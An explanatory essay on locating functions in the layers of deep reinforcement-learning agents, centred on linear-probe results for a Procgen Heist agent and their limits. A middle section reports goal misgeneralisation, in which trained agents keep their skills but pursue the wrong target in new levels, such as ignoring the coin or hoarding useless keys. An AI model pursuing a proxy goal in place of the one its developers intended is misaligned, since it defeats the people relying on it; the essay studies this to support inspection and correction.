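# Do early layers find the goal and later layers choose the action? Locating functions in the layers of deep reinforcement-learning agents

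## The agents, their layers and the claim

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to act by trial and error. The network takes in an observation, such as one frame of a video game, and outputs a probability for each available action. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Nobody specifies how the network should turn an observation into an action, so researchers have to examine the inside of the trained network to find out.

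Some researchers describe a division by depth, in which the layers near the image work out which object the agent is after and the layers near the output work out how to get there. The clearest version comes from the Heist study, a master's thesis on an agent that plays a small maze game called Heist. Whether this description is right depends a good deal on what it means. "This layer finds the goal" can be a modest claim about a layer's activations (the numbers its units produce on a given image) or a very ambitious one about how the whole agent works.

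### From image to move

Heist belongs to Procgen, a suite of sixteen simple video games with levels generated at random by a program. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced the suite to test whether agents learn skills or merely memorise levels. They designed the games so that success depends mainly on spotting the critical objects on the screen and making suitable motor responses. These two parts of the task resemble the proposed division between early and later layers, but a network that solves the task need not be divided in the same way.

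In every Procgen game, the agent receives a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels (12,288 numbers) and chooses one of 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games. In the standard set-up, the agent has no memory and sees one frame at a time, so it can only tell that it picked up a key twenty steps ago if the current frame shows it.

The network has two outputs. The first is a list of 15 logits, one per action. The program converts them to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The agent then picks an action at random according to those probabilities. The second output is the value estimate, a single number that predicts future reward, with a reward t steps away multiplied by 0.999 to the power t. Researchers call the part of the network that produces the probabilities the actor and the part that produces the value estimate the critic. In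 the five-convolution design that the Heist agent follows, the actor and critic share every layer before the last.

The training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. The current network plays for a while, 256 steps in each of 64 or more parallel copies of the game in Cobbe and colleagues' settings. For each step the algorithm then computes an advantage A, roughly how much better things turned out than the critic had predicted. It raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the others, within limits. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

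min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A),

where "clip" cuts ρ off at 0.8 and 1.2. The algorithm gains nothing by making a good action more than 20 per cent likelier in one round of updates, so a single lucky game cannot rewrite the policy. Further terms pull the critic's estimates towards the returns that actually came in and pay the actor a small bonus for keeping some randomness.

This objective has no term for a key, a target or a layer. Error signals run back from both outputs through the whole network, and training can produce any arrangement of the computation that earns reward. In Heist, the critic can use the number of keys still to collect to estimate how far off the reward is. A shared layer could therefore carry a very clean signal of the current target that mostly affects the value estimate and hardly affects the agent's moves.

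### Maze, CoinRun and Heist

Three of the Procgen games matter for what follows. In Maze, a mouse looks for a single piece of cheese in a maze of anything from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares. CoinRun is a side-scrolling platform game: the player starts at the far left, the coin lies at the far right, and in between are saws, pacing enemies and chasms. (An older version of CoinRun also paints the player's velocity into a corner of the image. The five-convolution network was built for that version, which makes the game somewhat easier to play from a single frame.)

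In Heist, the player moves through a maze to reach a gem behind locks of up to three colours. Each lock opens only with the key of its colour, and the keys are scattered around the maze. In the Heist study's levels, the order is always blue key, green key, red key, gem, though easier levels have fewer locks or only the gem. The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the player holds, so an agent without memory can tell how far through the sequence it is.

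This sequence makes Heist a better place than Maze to look for goal identification. In Maze the target is always the cheese, and only its location varies. In Heist the agent's current target changes up to three times in an episode, so a researcher can look separately, at different depths of the network, for which entity the agent is pursuing and which way it is about to move.

The Heist agent trained for about 800 million steps and reached an average reward of 9.99 out of 10. Its training differed from the usual Procgen recipe in one respect. It used an unlimited supply of levels instead of a fixed set of 200 or 500, because the small network never learned a working policy from so few. This fits earlier findings by Cobbe and colleagues. Their agents overfit small sets of levels badly and sometimes needed 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on old ones, and one small, older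 type of network almost completely failed to learn the games. The study saved 60 snapshots of the network during training, but most of its results come from a single snapshot, so the claim rests mostly on one network at one point in its training on one game.

### Five convolutions and three dense layers

The standard Procgen network, known as IMPALA, has 15 convolutional layers. The Heist agent uses a smaller network derived from it, with five, which its designers made for CoinRun in the hope that people could interpret it.

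A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of its input. The first layer, conv1a, has 16 filters, each covering a patch of 7 × 7 pixels in three colours. At every position, a filter multiplies the pixels in its patch by its weights and adds up the products. The grid of results is one channel. Negative results then become zero. Pooling follows conv1a, conv2b, conv3a and conv4a. It merges each 2 × 2 block of a channel into one number (here the square root of the sum of the squares), which halves the channel's width and height.

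| Layer | Make-up | Map size | Pixels one unit can see, across |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 16 filters, 7 × 7 | 64 × 64 | 7 |
| conv2a | 32 filters, 5 × 5 | 32 × 32 | 16 |
| conv2b | 32 filters, 5 × 5 | 32 × 32 | 24 |
| conv3a | 32 filters, 5 × 5 | 16 × 16 | 42 |
| conv4a | 32 filters, 5 × 5 | 8 × 8 | 78 |
| fc1 | 256 units | none | whole image |
| fc2 | 512 units | none | whole image |
| fc3 | 15 logits and the value estimate | none | whole image |

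The last pooling step outputs 32 maps, each 4 × 4, for a total of 512 numbers. Every unit in fc1, the first fully connected (or dense) layer, receives all 512.

The last column of the table gives the receptive field, the region of the original image that can influence a given unit. Calculating it means tracking its width r and the distance j, in pixels, between the fields of neighbouring units. Both start at 1. A filter of width k adds (k − 1) × j to r and leaves j unchanged. A pooling step adds j to r and then doubles j.

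- conv1a: 1 + 6 × 1 = 7. Pooling makes this 8, with j = 2.
- conv2a: 8 + 4 × 2 = 16.
- conv2b: 16 + 4 × 2 = 24. Pooling makes this 26, with j = 4.
- conv3a: 26 + 4 × 4 = 42. Pooling makes this 46, with j = 8.
- conv4a: 46 + 4 × 8 = 78.

By conv4a, a unit's receptive field is 78 pixels wide, which is wider than the 64-pixel image. Even so, only the four central units of each 8 × 8 map cover the whole image, because the other units' fields are too far off-centre. A corner unit covers 43 × 43 pixels, a bit under half the area.

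These widths limit what a single unit can compute. A conv1a unit covers a patch 7 pixels across, enough to detect a colour or an edge. A conv2a unit cannot compare a key at the bottom left with the row of collected keys at the top right, because its 16-pixel field cannot contain both. The layer as a whole does cover both, in different units, so a classifier that reads the whole layer can combine them. The limits are much looser from conv3a onwards, where a unit can take in the player, a nearby key and the walls between them, which is most of the information needed to work out a direction. Conversely, fc1 receives a summary of the whole screen and could be where the network works out which key comes next.

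The architecture favours a division of labour between the convolutional and dense layers but does not force one. Convolutional filters treat every position alike, which suits recognising a key wherever it lies, whereas fc1 has separate weights for each position, which suits turning the key's position into a direction to move. The designers had something like this in mind when they cut convolutional layers and added dense ones, since they wanted to leave room for non-visual processing. With 15 actions, roughly 270,000 of the network's about 360,000 weights are in the dense layers. The designers also removed the skip connections, which let activations in IMPALA bypass a layer. Everything that reaches the output has therefore passed through every layer, which affects what an experimenter can learn by removing one.

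### What the claim could mean

The Heist study claims that the network chooses an action in two stages. First, the layers from conv2a to conv4a identify the current target, before the network plans how to reach it. Then fc1 and fc2 turn this explicit representation of the target into navigation commands, from which the last layer produces the action. The study bases this claim on linear probes and cites as further support the finding that editing convolutional activations can redirect the agent.

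"Identify" and "turn into" describe computation, and a reader can accept much of the evidence without accepting that description. The weakest version of the claim is that information about the target can be decoded from the convolutional layers. A linear probe tests this. The researcher records a layer's activations on many frames, labels each frame with the current target, fits a linear classifier, and scores it on frames that weren't used to fit it. Because the agent has no memory, the raw pixels already contain all the information available to the network, so it is unsurprising that a layer contains information about the target. A good score also shows that this information is in a simple form, but not whether later layers use that form.

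The claim that the network uses the information at that layer is stronger, and testing it requires an intervention. The experimenter changes the information and checks whether behaviour changes too. The intervention may be ablation, which overwrites a unit, channel or layer; resampling, which substitutes activations recorded on a different image; or steering, which shifts activations by a chosen amount. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports interventions on a 15-convolution Maze agent. About halfway through the network, eleven of 128 channels track the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced those channels' activations with ones recorded on a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent tended to act as if the cheese were at that other location, an effect on behaviour that a probe could not have shown. The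 usual concern about such experiments is that an edit can push activations off-distribution, outside the range that occurs in ordinary play. The response then shows what an experimenter can make the network do, which may differ from what it does when left alone.

To claim localisation in the full sense is to claim that the computation happens in this part of the network and nowhere else. Finding one place where a network handles its goal does not rule out others. Mini and colleagues could steer the Maze agent by editing the eleven channels, but moving the actual cheese steered it more reliably, so they concluded that the network has other cheese-tracking machinery that they had not found. They call its goal representations redundant and distributed. Good evidence for "nowhere else" would be a double dissociation, in which damage to the convolutional layers spoils the choice of target but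 spares movement, and damage to the dense layers does the reverse. Even the first half is hard to obtain in the Heist network. It has no skip connections, so wiping out the whole of conv3a cuts the output off from the image, and the agent loses every ability at once. Separating the functions therefore requires partial damage.

The claim that part of a network finds the goal may also mean that it does so in new situations, which is probably how most people understand it. On ordinary Heist levels, the next object the player needs is always the first one remaining in the order blue, green, red, gem. Probing and ablation on these levels therefore can't distinguish a part that finds the goal from one that only looks for the first remaining object in that order. Researchers can tell them apart only by removing the locks, so that the player could walk straight to the gem. The Heist agent usually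 still goes for the blue key in that situation. Tests of this kind put the agent in levels unlike its training levels, or move a part from one agent into another and check whether it still works.

### Goal misgeneralisation

The behaviour of whole agents in new situations is also why people outside the study of video games care where a network stores its goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed that an agent can keep its skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal. They trained a CoinRun agent on levels with the coin always at the far right, then placed the coin at random. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. In Maze, an agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner headed for that corner wherever the cheese was.

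Their definition separates goal misgeneralisation from incompetence by comparing two explanations of τ, the record of what the agent did in the new environment. One supposes that the agent was optimising a reward function, drawn from a prior over reward functions, and gives τ the probability p_agt(τ). The other supposes that the agent was following a fixed policy with no goal, drawn from a prior over policies, and gives τ the probability p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but p_agt(τ) is, on average, greater than p_dev(τ), meaning that the agent does badly but pursuit of a goal explains its behaviour better than a fixed policy does. Langosco and colleagues could compute both probabilities in a small grid world. There, a policy that walked to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that had memorised a route and got lost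 had a probability of 0.07. In larger environments the calculation is infeasible, and the diagnosis depends on judging what goal the agent appears to be pursuing.

Langosco and colleagues also adapted Heist into a game with many keys and chests in which only opening a chest earns reward. They trained an agent with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the top right corner. Such an agent surely has internal signals for keys, and a probe might well read them with high accuracy. But because the reward was for opening chests, it is less clear whether the layer carrying those signals should be called the part that identifies the goal.

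An agent may not have a single goal to locate. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall in CoinRun permeable and found that the critic gave its highest value estimates to positions just in front of the wall, while the actor ran on through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. The critic and the actor had learned different proxies for the coin. Mini and colleagues found that their Maze agent sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. Three distances measured in the maze predicted which with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese", so the agent's choice of goal depended at least partly on its surroundings.

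Better training is the obvious remedy for goal misgeneralisation. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the CoinRun training levels helped a lot. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises expected reward, but not when it minimises worst-case regret, the largest shortfall from the best achievable result in any environment. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the policy the theory requires.

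If one part of a network set the goal and another supplied the skills, a person could inspect the first part before deploying the agent, or change the goal and keep everything else the agent had learned. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an attempt at this in a small agent, inspired by Wentworth's 2022 proposal, "retargeting the search". The experiment revealed reflexes, each tied to a particular goal, that the experimenter could only partly redirect. It did not reveal any goal-directed reasoning that could be pointed at a new target. In an agent that runs on such reflexes, the goal and the choice of movement are not separate, so they cannot be divided at a boundary between layers.

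## What linear probes read from each layer

The main evidence for such a boundary in the Heist agent is the accuracy of two linear probes at each of seven layers. One probe predicts the agent's current target from the layer's activations, and the other predicts the direction of movement.

### How a probe works

A probe's input, h, is one layer's activations on a single frame of play. For a convolutional layer, h is a single list of the activations at every position in every channel. The agent's weights stay fixed throughout.

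Each frame then needs a label for the agent's current target. In Heist, this label can come from the state of the game. If the blue key is still in the maze, the target is the blue key. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* instead takes the label from behaviour, using the next item the agent gathers, crafts or interacts with. The two methods agree while the agent plays well, but when it pursues something useless, only the behavioural label could identify what it was pursuing.

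The probe itself is very simple:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

W has one row of weights per class, so it has four rows for Heist's four entities. Multiplying a row by h and adding an offset from b gives that entity a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as it does for the agent's logits. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. The researcher then measures how often the probe is right on frames kept out of training, and trains a new probe for the next layer.

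Consecutive frames of a game are almost identical, so splitting frames at random puts near-copies in both the training and test sets and inflates the probe's score. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States and Integration into a Cognitive Architecture*, avoided this in a study of a robot controller by assigning whole episodes to either training or testing. They also excluded any label that was true on fewer than 1 per cent or more than 99 per cent of frames, since a probe could score well on those by always giving the same answer.

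A linear probe can add up evidence but cannot multiply one activation by another, and this affects what it can read. Suppose a layer has one map marking the player and another marking the current target. Whether the target lies to the left is then easy to read: weight each square by its column number and subtract one total from the other. Now suppose the layer has a separate map for each key and the gem. The probe would first have to select the right map, depending on which keys are left, and that selection is a kind of multiplication. So direction could well become easier to read after a network has singled out its target, which is part of what makes the two-stage account plausible to begin with. (Walls complicate this, as the way to a key on the left may start to the right.)

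Probes on different layers also differ greatly in size. A probe on all of conv1a has 16 × 64 × 64 = 65,536 inputs per class, or about 262,000 weights for four entities, while a probe on fc2 has 512 inputs per class, or about 2,000 weights. Researchers can avoid such large probes by reading local regions of a layer instead of the whole layer at once.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses linear probes to study an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Each probe applies the same weights at every square of the board, so it has only 160 or 1,440 parameters. The study trained the probes on 106,600 steps of play and tested them on 25,700 steps from a separate set of levels.

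### The Heist table

The Heist probes gave these results. The second column follows from the layer sizes, and the published results skip conv2b.

| Layer | Inputs per class | Entity accuracy (%) | Direction accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 65,536 | 20.0 | 25.1 |
| conv2a | 32,768 | 96.6 | 42.7 |
| conv3a | 8,192 | 99.3 | 63.6 |
| conv4a | 2,048 | 97.6 | 51.7 |
| fc1 | 256 | 87.5 | 62.9 |
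| fc2 | 512 | 76.8 | 67.3 |
| fc3 | 16 | 20.4 | 21.1 |

The Heist study bases its two stages on this table. In the first, entity accuracy rises sharply between conv1a and conv2a and peaks at conv3a, while direction is still fairly hard to read. In the second, at fc1 and fc2, entity accuracy drops and direction accuracy climbs to its peak. Both accuracies collapse at fc3, which the study attributes to compression into the network's final outputs.

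The collapse at fc3 is strange because that layer contains the logits that determine the agent's moves, and the score at conv1a is also odd. But the two-stage interpretation depends mostly on the five layers between them.

The entity column fits the account quite well. Probe accuracy is nearly perfect in the later convolutional layers and then falls by about ten points at each dense layer, so some information about the target becomes harder to read there.

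The direction column fits much less well. A probe on conv3a already gets the direction right 63.6 per cent of the time, and the best dense layer reaches 67.3 per cent. Accuracy starts at 25.1 per cent, so 38.5 of the 42.2 points gained come by conv3a, the third row of the table, well before the supposed navigation stage. The first layer of that stage, fc1, scores slightly below conv3a.

Direction accuracy appears to rise strongly in the dense layers only when measured from conv4a, where it dips to 51.7 per cent. The Heist network has no skip connections, so whatever a probe reads in fc1 must have come through conv4a. If the 62.9 per cent at fc1 is right, conv4a holds at least that much information about direction, in a form that its own probe did not detect. The same could be true of the low score at conv2a.

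The 3.7-point gain could also be due to chance. If each probe had been scored on its own 1,000 independent frames, the difference between their accuracies would have a standard error of about 2.1 points. Frames from the same episode resemble one another, so the effective number of frames is smaller.

At fc1, the probes identify the entity correctly 87.5 per cent of the time and the direction 62.9 per cent. At fc2, the figures are 76.8 and 67.3 per cent. The gap narrows, but entity accuracy remains higher at every layer where the probes do better than chance. Some of the gap may be unrelated to the network. The agent samples its moves at random from its action probabilities, so if the labels are its actual moves, even a perfect probe would make mistakes. The critic may also account for some of the gap, since it too reads from fc2 and uses information about the current target.

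The table shows opposite trends across conv4a, fc1 and fc2, but not a clean handover. In a clean handover, direction would be hard to read before the dense layers, and the target would be mostly unreadable by the last of them.

### Cheese at one fixed square

A second Procgen agent has probe scores for almost every part of its network. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, built a simplified IMPALA network with a different kind of convolutional layer. An ordinary layer sets negative results to zero. Theirs runs two convolutions, with filters U and V, over the same input x and multiplies the results position by position:

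(x * U) ⊙ (x * V)

A bilinear layer's output is a quadratic function of its input, which makes the layer much easier to analyse from its weights alone. Bilinear agents did about as well as ordinary ones, and sometimes better, on easy levels of Maze, Heist, Plunder and Dodgeball.

Oozeer and colleagues collected 2,000 mazes with the cheese at square (8, 14) and 2,000 with no cheese, and trained probes on the Maze agent to tell them apart. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a probe's "cheese" answers that are correct with the share of mazes with cheese that it finds. The formula is F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct "cheese" answers, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The paper does not state whether the scores come from held-out mazes.

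The network starts with one convolution, where the linear probe scored 99.88 per cent. Three sequences follow, each with a convolution, a pooling step and two residual blocks. In each residual block, a skip connection adds the block's unchanged input to the output of a bilinear convolution.

| F1 score (%) | Sequence 0 | Sequence 1 | Sequence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
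| Pooling | 99.88 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| First block, output | 99.88 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| First block, bilinear convolution alone | 59.28 | 42.75 | 69.07 |
| Second block, output | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Second block, bilinear convolution alone | 69.07 | 0.00 | 40.12 |

The next figures are 68.36 per cent for the dense layer, 81.20 per cent for the logits and 2.73 per cent for the value estimate. Oddly, the figure for the logits is higher than the figure for the dense layer that feeds them.

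The cheese is therefore almost perfectly readable from the first convolution to the last block and much less readable afterwards, similar to the entity column for Heist. But the scores for the bilinear convolutions alone suggest that the long run of 100s has little to do with the computation in each block. The skip connection is enough to keep the cheese readable at a block's output, even if the block adds no information about it.

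The low scores are hard to rank. On an evenly split set of mazes, a probe that always answers "cheese" gets an F1 of 66.7 per cent, and one that never does gets 0. The dense layer's 68.36 is barely above the first score and the value estimate's 2.73 is close to the second, so both may reflect almost no information about the cheese, despite the large gap between them.

The task is also far easier than identifying the current target. The cheese is at (8, 14) in every maze that has it, so the probe can put its weights on that square and detect the cheese's colour. A linear classifier on the raw pixels could probably do the same. The other mazes have no cheese, so the probe can also succeed by detecting any sign of cheese, without distinguishing cheese at (8, 14) from cheese elsewhere.

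In Heist, several entities can be on the screen at once, and the probe has to predict which one comes next. The answer depends on what the player has already collected, so a high score suggests that the activations carry information about the agent's progress through the level. A high score in the cheese task can come from object detection alone, though Maze has only one thing to pursue, so detecting it is most of what goal identification could mean in that game. But Oozeer and colleagues trained no probe for direction, so their results can't show whether direction becomes easier to read as the cheese becomes harder to read.

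They went further than the Heist study in connecting a probe to the network's weights. They arranged the probe's weights in a grid, with a row for each channel and a column for each position, and used singular value decomposition to split the grid into patterns. Each pattern pairs one mixture of channels with one map of positions. A probe that used only the cheese's square would need a single pattern. But the largest pattern accounted for only 30 per cent of the variance, and it took 16 to reach 90 per cent, so the probe used much more of the maze than the cheese's square.

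Next they took the channel mixture from the largest pattern and looked for the filters in the preceding bilinear layer that produce it. For a patch of input x, the layer's output along that mixture is a weighted sum of squares, Σ λᵢ(fᵢ · x)², where each fᵢ is a filter and each λᵢ is its positive or negative weight. The leading positive filter responded to various patterns, but most strongly to the cheese. The leading negative filter cancelled the responses to the other patterns and left the response to the cheese. Together the two filters detect the cheese, which is better evidence about the network's computation than the probe score was.

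A probe can succeed even when no single channel looks like a cheese detector, because it can combine dozens of channels that each respond slightly differently to yellow. A person looking at one map at a time cannot do this. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined the first layer of a 15-convolution Maze agent by eye and found channels that responded to walls, paths and corners, but none that singled out the mouse or the cheese. In the next block they looked at, some channels picked out the mouse, but none picked out the cheese. Their network differs from the bilinear agent and was trained with the cheese in a restricted area, so the contrast with the bilinear agent's 99.88 per cent is only suggestive.

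### Robots and other agents that see images

Most of the recent layer-by-layer probing of agents that act from images has been done on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. These models mostly learn by imitating demonstrations. They are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches alongside the words, so they have no boundary between convolutional and dense layers to test. Probing them can still show whether agents in general tend to represent objects in early layers and actions in later ones.

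Lu and colleagues tested whether OpenVLA encodes facts about objects in earlier layers than facts about actions. They trained two probes on each of the model's 33 sets of hidden activations. One predicted facts about objects, such as whether the bowl is on the plate, and the other predicted facts about the action, such as whether the robot has grasped the bowl or should be moving towards the plate. Many of these facts can be true at once, so the probes gave each its own yes-or-no probability rather than using softmax. Both kinds of probe scored above 90 per cent at most layers and much lower at the first, but the results did not show object facts being encoded before action facts.

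Lu and colleagues attribute this result to their data. They used 50 successful episodes in which every object except two bowls always started in the same place and the destination was always the plate. With so little variation, probing was easy at every depth, which could have hidden a real difference between layers. The near-perfect entity scores in Heist may have the same problem, because the order of targets never changes.

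*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses more varied data. The experimenters teleported the arm and the target object of MolmoBot, a simulated robot, so that the two positions varied almost independently, and they tested the probes in houses held out of training. MolmoBot has a vision-language part, which reads the images and the instruction, and an action part, which generates the movements. In the vision-language part, the gripper's position was readable from the first layer, while the target's position became readable at layer 12 and was clearest at layers 18 to 21. In the action part, the target's position was readable only from layer 18.

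In MolmoBot, then, the target becomes readable late, at about the same depth as part of the action. By layer 20 of the vision-language part, a probe could predict how far the robot was about to open or close its gripper with an R² of 0.86 (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). Most of the signal for the target was in the activations for the instruction's words and the final position in the sequence, with very little in the image patches. The target probably becomes readable late because MolmoBot has to match an instruction to one of several objects, whereas the Heist agent only has to check which key comes next in a fixed order. How early a target becomes readable may depend largely on how hard it is to work out.

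A goal can also be easy to read without having much influence on the robot. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied five vision-language-action models and found that linear probes could easily read the instruction from the activations. But in four of the five, the instruction influenced the robot's actions less than the images did whenever the scene alone made the task clear.

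There is also evidence that learning to act makes late layers lose information about the scene. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) compares one vision-language model before and after training on robot actions, using a probe at each of 36 layers to estimate the distance of objects in the image. Before action training, the probe's score rose towards the end of the network and finished at 0.752. Afterwards, it was lower at every layer and fell to 0.506 at the last. The architecture and probe design were the same both times, so neither explains the change. The fall resembles the decline of entity accuracy in Heist's dense layers, although distance is a property of the scene and not a goal.

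Reinforcement learning can also leave the early layers largely unchanged. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) examines vision-language models at 11 training snapshots. In Sokoban, probe accuracy in the vision encoder, which processes the image first, stayed between 20.71 and 23.57 per cent. The improvements came in the language-model layers, which come later. These models start with a vision encoder that has already learned from huge numbers of images, whereas the Heist agent had to learn to see and to act from the same reward, so its early layers had much more to learn.

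Architecture can change the shape of the curve even for the same game and property. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) probes two networks that predict the next frames of Breakout and Pong, so that an agent can train on the predictions instead of the game. In IRIS, a transformer whose layers all have the same width, the ball's horizontal position in Breakout was about equally readable at every layer, with an R² of 0.84 at the first and 0.85 at the last. In DIAMOND, which narrows towards the middle and then widens, readability peaked at the narrowest point. The Heist network also narrows, from 65,536 numbers at conv1a to 256 at fc1, which may explain some of the rise and fall in its table.

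## Why probe accuracy does not measure what a layer does

Conv2a receives only the output of conv1a, so any information it holds about the Heist agent's target must already have been in conv1a. The rise in entity accuracy from 20.0 per cent at conv1a to 96.6 per cent at conv2a therefore does not show that the agent determines its target at conv2a.

### Information along a chain of layers

Information theory makes this precise. The mutual information I(T; h) between the current target T and a layer's activations h is the number of bits by which seeing h reduces one's uncertainty about T. With four equally common targets it is at most 2 bits. If X, Y and Z form a chain, so that Z depends on X only through Y, then

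I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

In the Heist agent, which has no memory and no skip connections, information about the target passes from the frame through conv1a, conv2a and so on to the logits. By the data-processing inequality, each layer holds at most as much of this information as the one before. An ideal classifier, with no limit on what it could compute, could therefore never do better on a later layer than on an earlier one. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) started from this inequality when it proposed probes as a general tool for studying networks.

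Linear probes can do better on later layers because they miss information that isn't linearly encoded in earlier ones. Suppose two units, a and b, are each 0 or 1, and the label is "exactly one of them is on". No linear classifier gets more than three of the four cases right. If the next layer computes u = a + b and v = max(0, a + b − 1), the label is u − 2v, so a linear probe gets all four cases right. The probe's accuracy rises even though both layers determine the label completely.

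Alain and Bengio found the same pattern in ResNet-50, a real image classifier with 50 layers. The error rate of linear probes for the object in the picture fell almost without interruption, from 99 per cent on the raw pixels to 31 per cent after the last block. They concluded that networks produce convenient representations, and that the quantity of information is a separate matter.

The rise in probe accuracy at conv2a shows that the layer put information about the target into a form that a weighted sum can extract. This is real computation, and it gives the two-stage account some support. The decline in the dense layers is more ambiguous, because those layers may have lost information about the target or may hold it in a form that a linear probe reads poorly.

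The agent samples its direction of movement from the logits alone, and the activations of any one layer completely determine the logits. Every layer, from the pixels onwards, therefore holds exactly the same amount of information about the move. If the direction labels are the moves the agent made, all the variation in the direction column, from 21.1 to 67.3 per cent, comes from the form of the information and the quality of the fit rather than the amount of information.

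The bilinear Maze agent has a rise that even "easier to read" cannot explain. The probe for cheese scored 68.36 per cent on the dense layer and 81.20 per cent on the logits. In the usual design, each logit is a weighted sum of the dense layer's outputs plus a constant, or Lh + c for the whole list. A linear probe on the logits then computes

W(Lh + c) + b = (WL)h + (Wc + b),

which is itself a linear probe on the dense layer. So if Oozeer and colleagues kept the usual design, a dense-layer probe with an F1 of 81.20 exists, and training did not find it. It may have overfitted the larger layer or stopped too soon. Training also minimises the average of −log p, and a probe that does better on that measure can do worse on F1. The 13-point gap is a fact about two probes.

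Skip connections change which parts of a network form a chain. In the bilinear agent, the chain runs through the block outputs, and each inner convolution is a side branch. The probe scored 0.00 on one side branch and 69.07 on the next, which is possible because the second takes its input from the main path, not from the first. Crediting a block with finding the cheese requires comparing the block's output with its input.

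### Why conv1a should score at least 70 per cent

In the Heist study, single channels of conv1a seem to support more accurate probes than the whole layer does. Five channels exceed 90 per cent accuracy on blue keys, five on red keys and three on the gem. The study proposes that conv1a builds these signals in separate channels, and that conv2a then integrates them into a representation that is linearly separable at the layer level.

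This can't be right as stated, at least if the single-channel probes were linear. A linear probe on the whole layer receives every channel and adds them up with weights, so it can copy any single-channel probe by giving the other 15 channels a weight of zero.

The conflict is sharper if "90 per cent on blue keys" is the accuracy, over all frames, of a yes-or-no linear probe for whether the blue key is the current target. A four-way linear probe can use the outputs of the best such probes for the blue key, the red key and the gem as the scores for those entities (positive for yes, negative for no) and always give the green key a score of zero. Whenever all three yes-or-no probes are right, the correct entity has the highest score. Each is wrong on fewer than 10 per cent of frames, so all three are right on more than 70 per cent. Conv1a therefore supports a four-way linear probe with an accuracy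 above 70 per cent, but the reported accuracy is 20.0 per cent.

Overfitting alone probably doesn't explain the conv1a probe's low accuracy. An overfitted probe usually keeps some of the real signal, but this one scored below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among four equally common entities. The probe could easily overfit, because it has 65,536 inputs per class, and a linear classifier with fewer frames than inputs can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe in this condition measures nothing, and suggested using a random subset of the activations or pooling each channel over its positions. Pooling to one number per channel would cut conv1a to 16 inputs.

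A failed fit is a more natural explanation for the low figure. Alain and Bengio point out that fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a false minimum. It can still stop far from the true minimum, or keep overshooting it if the steps are too big for so wide a layer. A probe fitted this badly may give the same answer on every frame, in which case its accuracy is the share of frames where that answer is correct. The agent surely spends more steps on some targets than on others, so a share of 20 per cent would not be surprising.

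The single-channel figures could also be less impressive than they look. If the blue key is the target on a quarter of frames, a yes-or-no probe that always outputs "no" is right 75 per cent of the time. If the figure is instead the share of blue-key frames that a probe labels "blue", a probe that always outputs "blue" scores 100 per cent. Or the label may have been which entity was on the screen rather than which was the target, in which case the channels are detecting colours, as one would expect of filters 7 pixels wide.

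Comparing the probes' accuracy on training frames with their accuracy on held-out frames would do much to identify the cause of the 20 per cent. High training accuracy with low held-out accuracy means overfitting, and low accuracy on both means a failed fit. The study's published summary gives neither figure, nor the number of frames, the share of each entity or the settings used to train the probes, so the cause remains unknown.

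### Why the logits should reveal the direction

The agent picks its move from the logits in fc3, yet a linear probe on that layer gets the direction right only 21.1 per cent of the time.

The best guess at the agent's next action is the action with the largest logit, and a linear probe can make that guess by copying the relevant logits. Some of the 15 actions may move the player the same way, which would make the copy inexact, but an agent that averages 9.99 out of 10 is not moving at random. The study's explanation, compression, could account for the target becoming hard to read from the logits. It can't explain the loss of the direction, because the logits encode the choice of move.

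Mislabelling alone would not explain the logits result either. If the study had paired each frame with the wrong move, such as the previous one, every layer's score would fall, yet the probe on fc2 reached 67.3 per cent with the same labels. A label that is fairly predictable from fc2 but not at all from the logits would have to be almost unrelated to the agent's next action.

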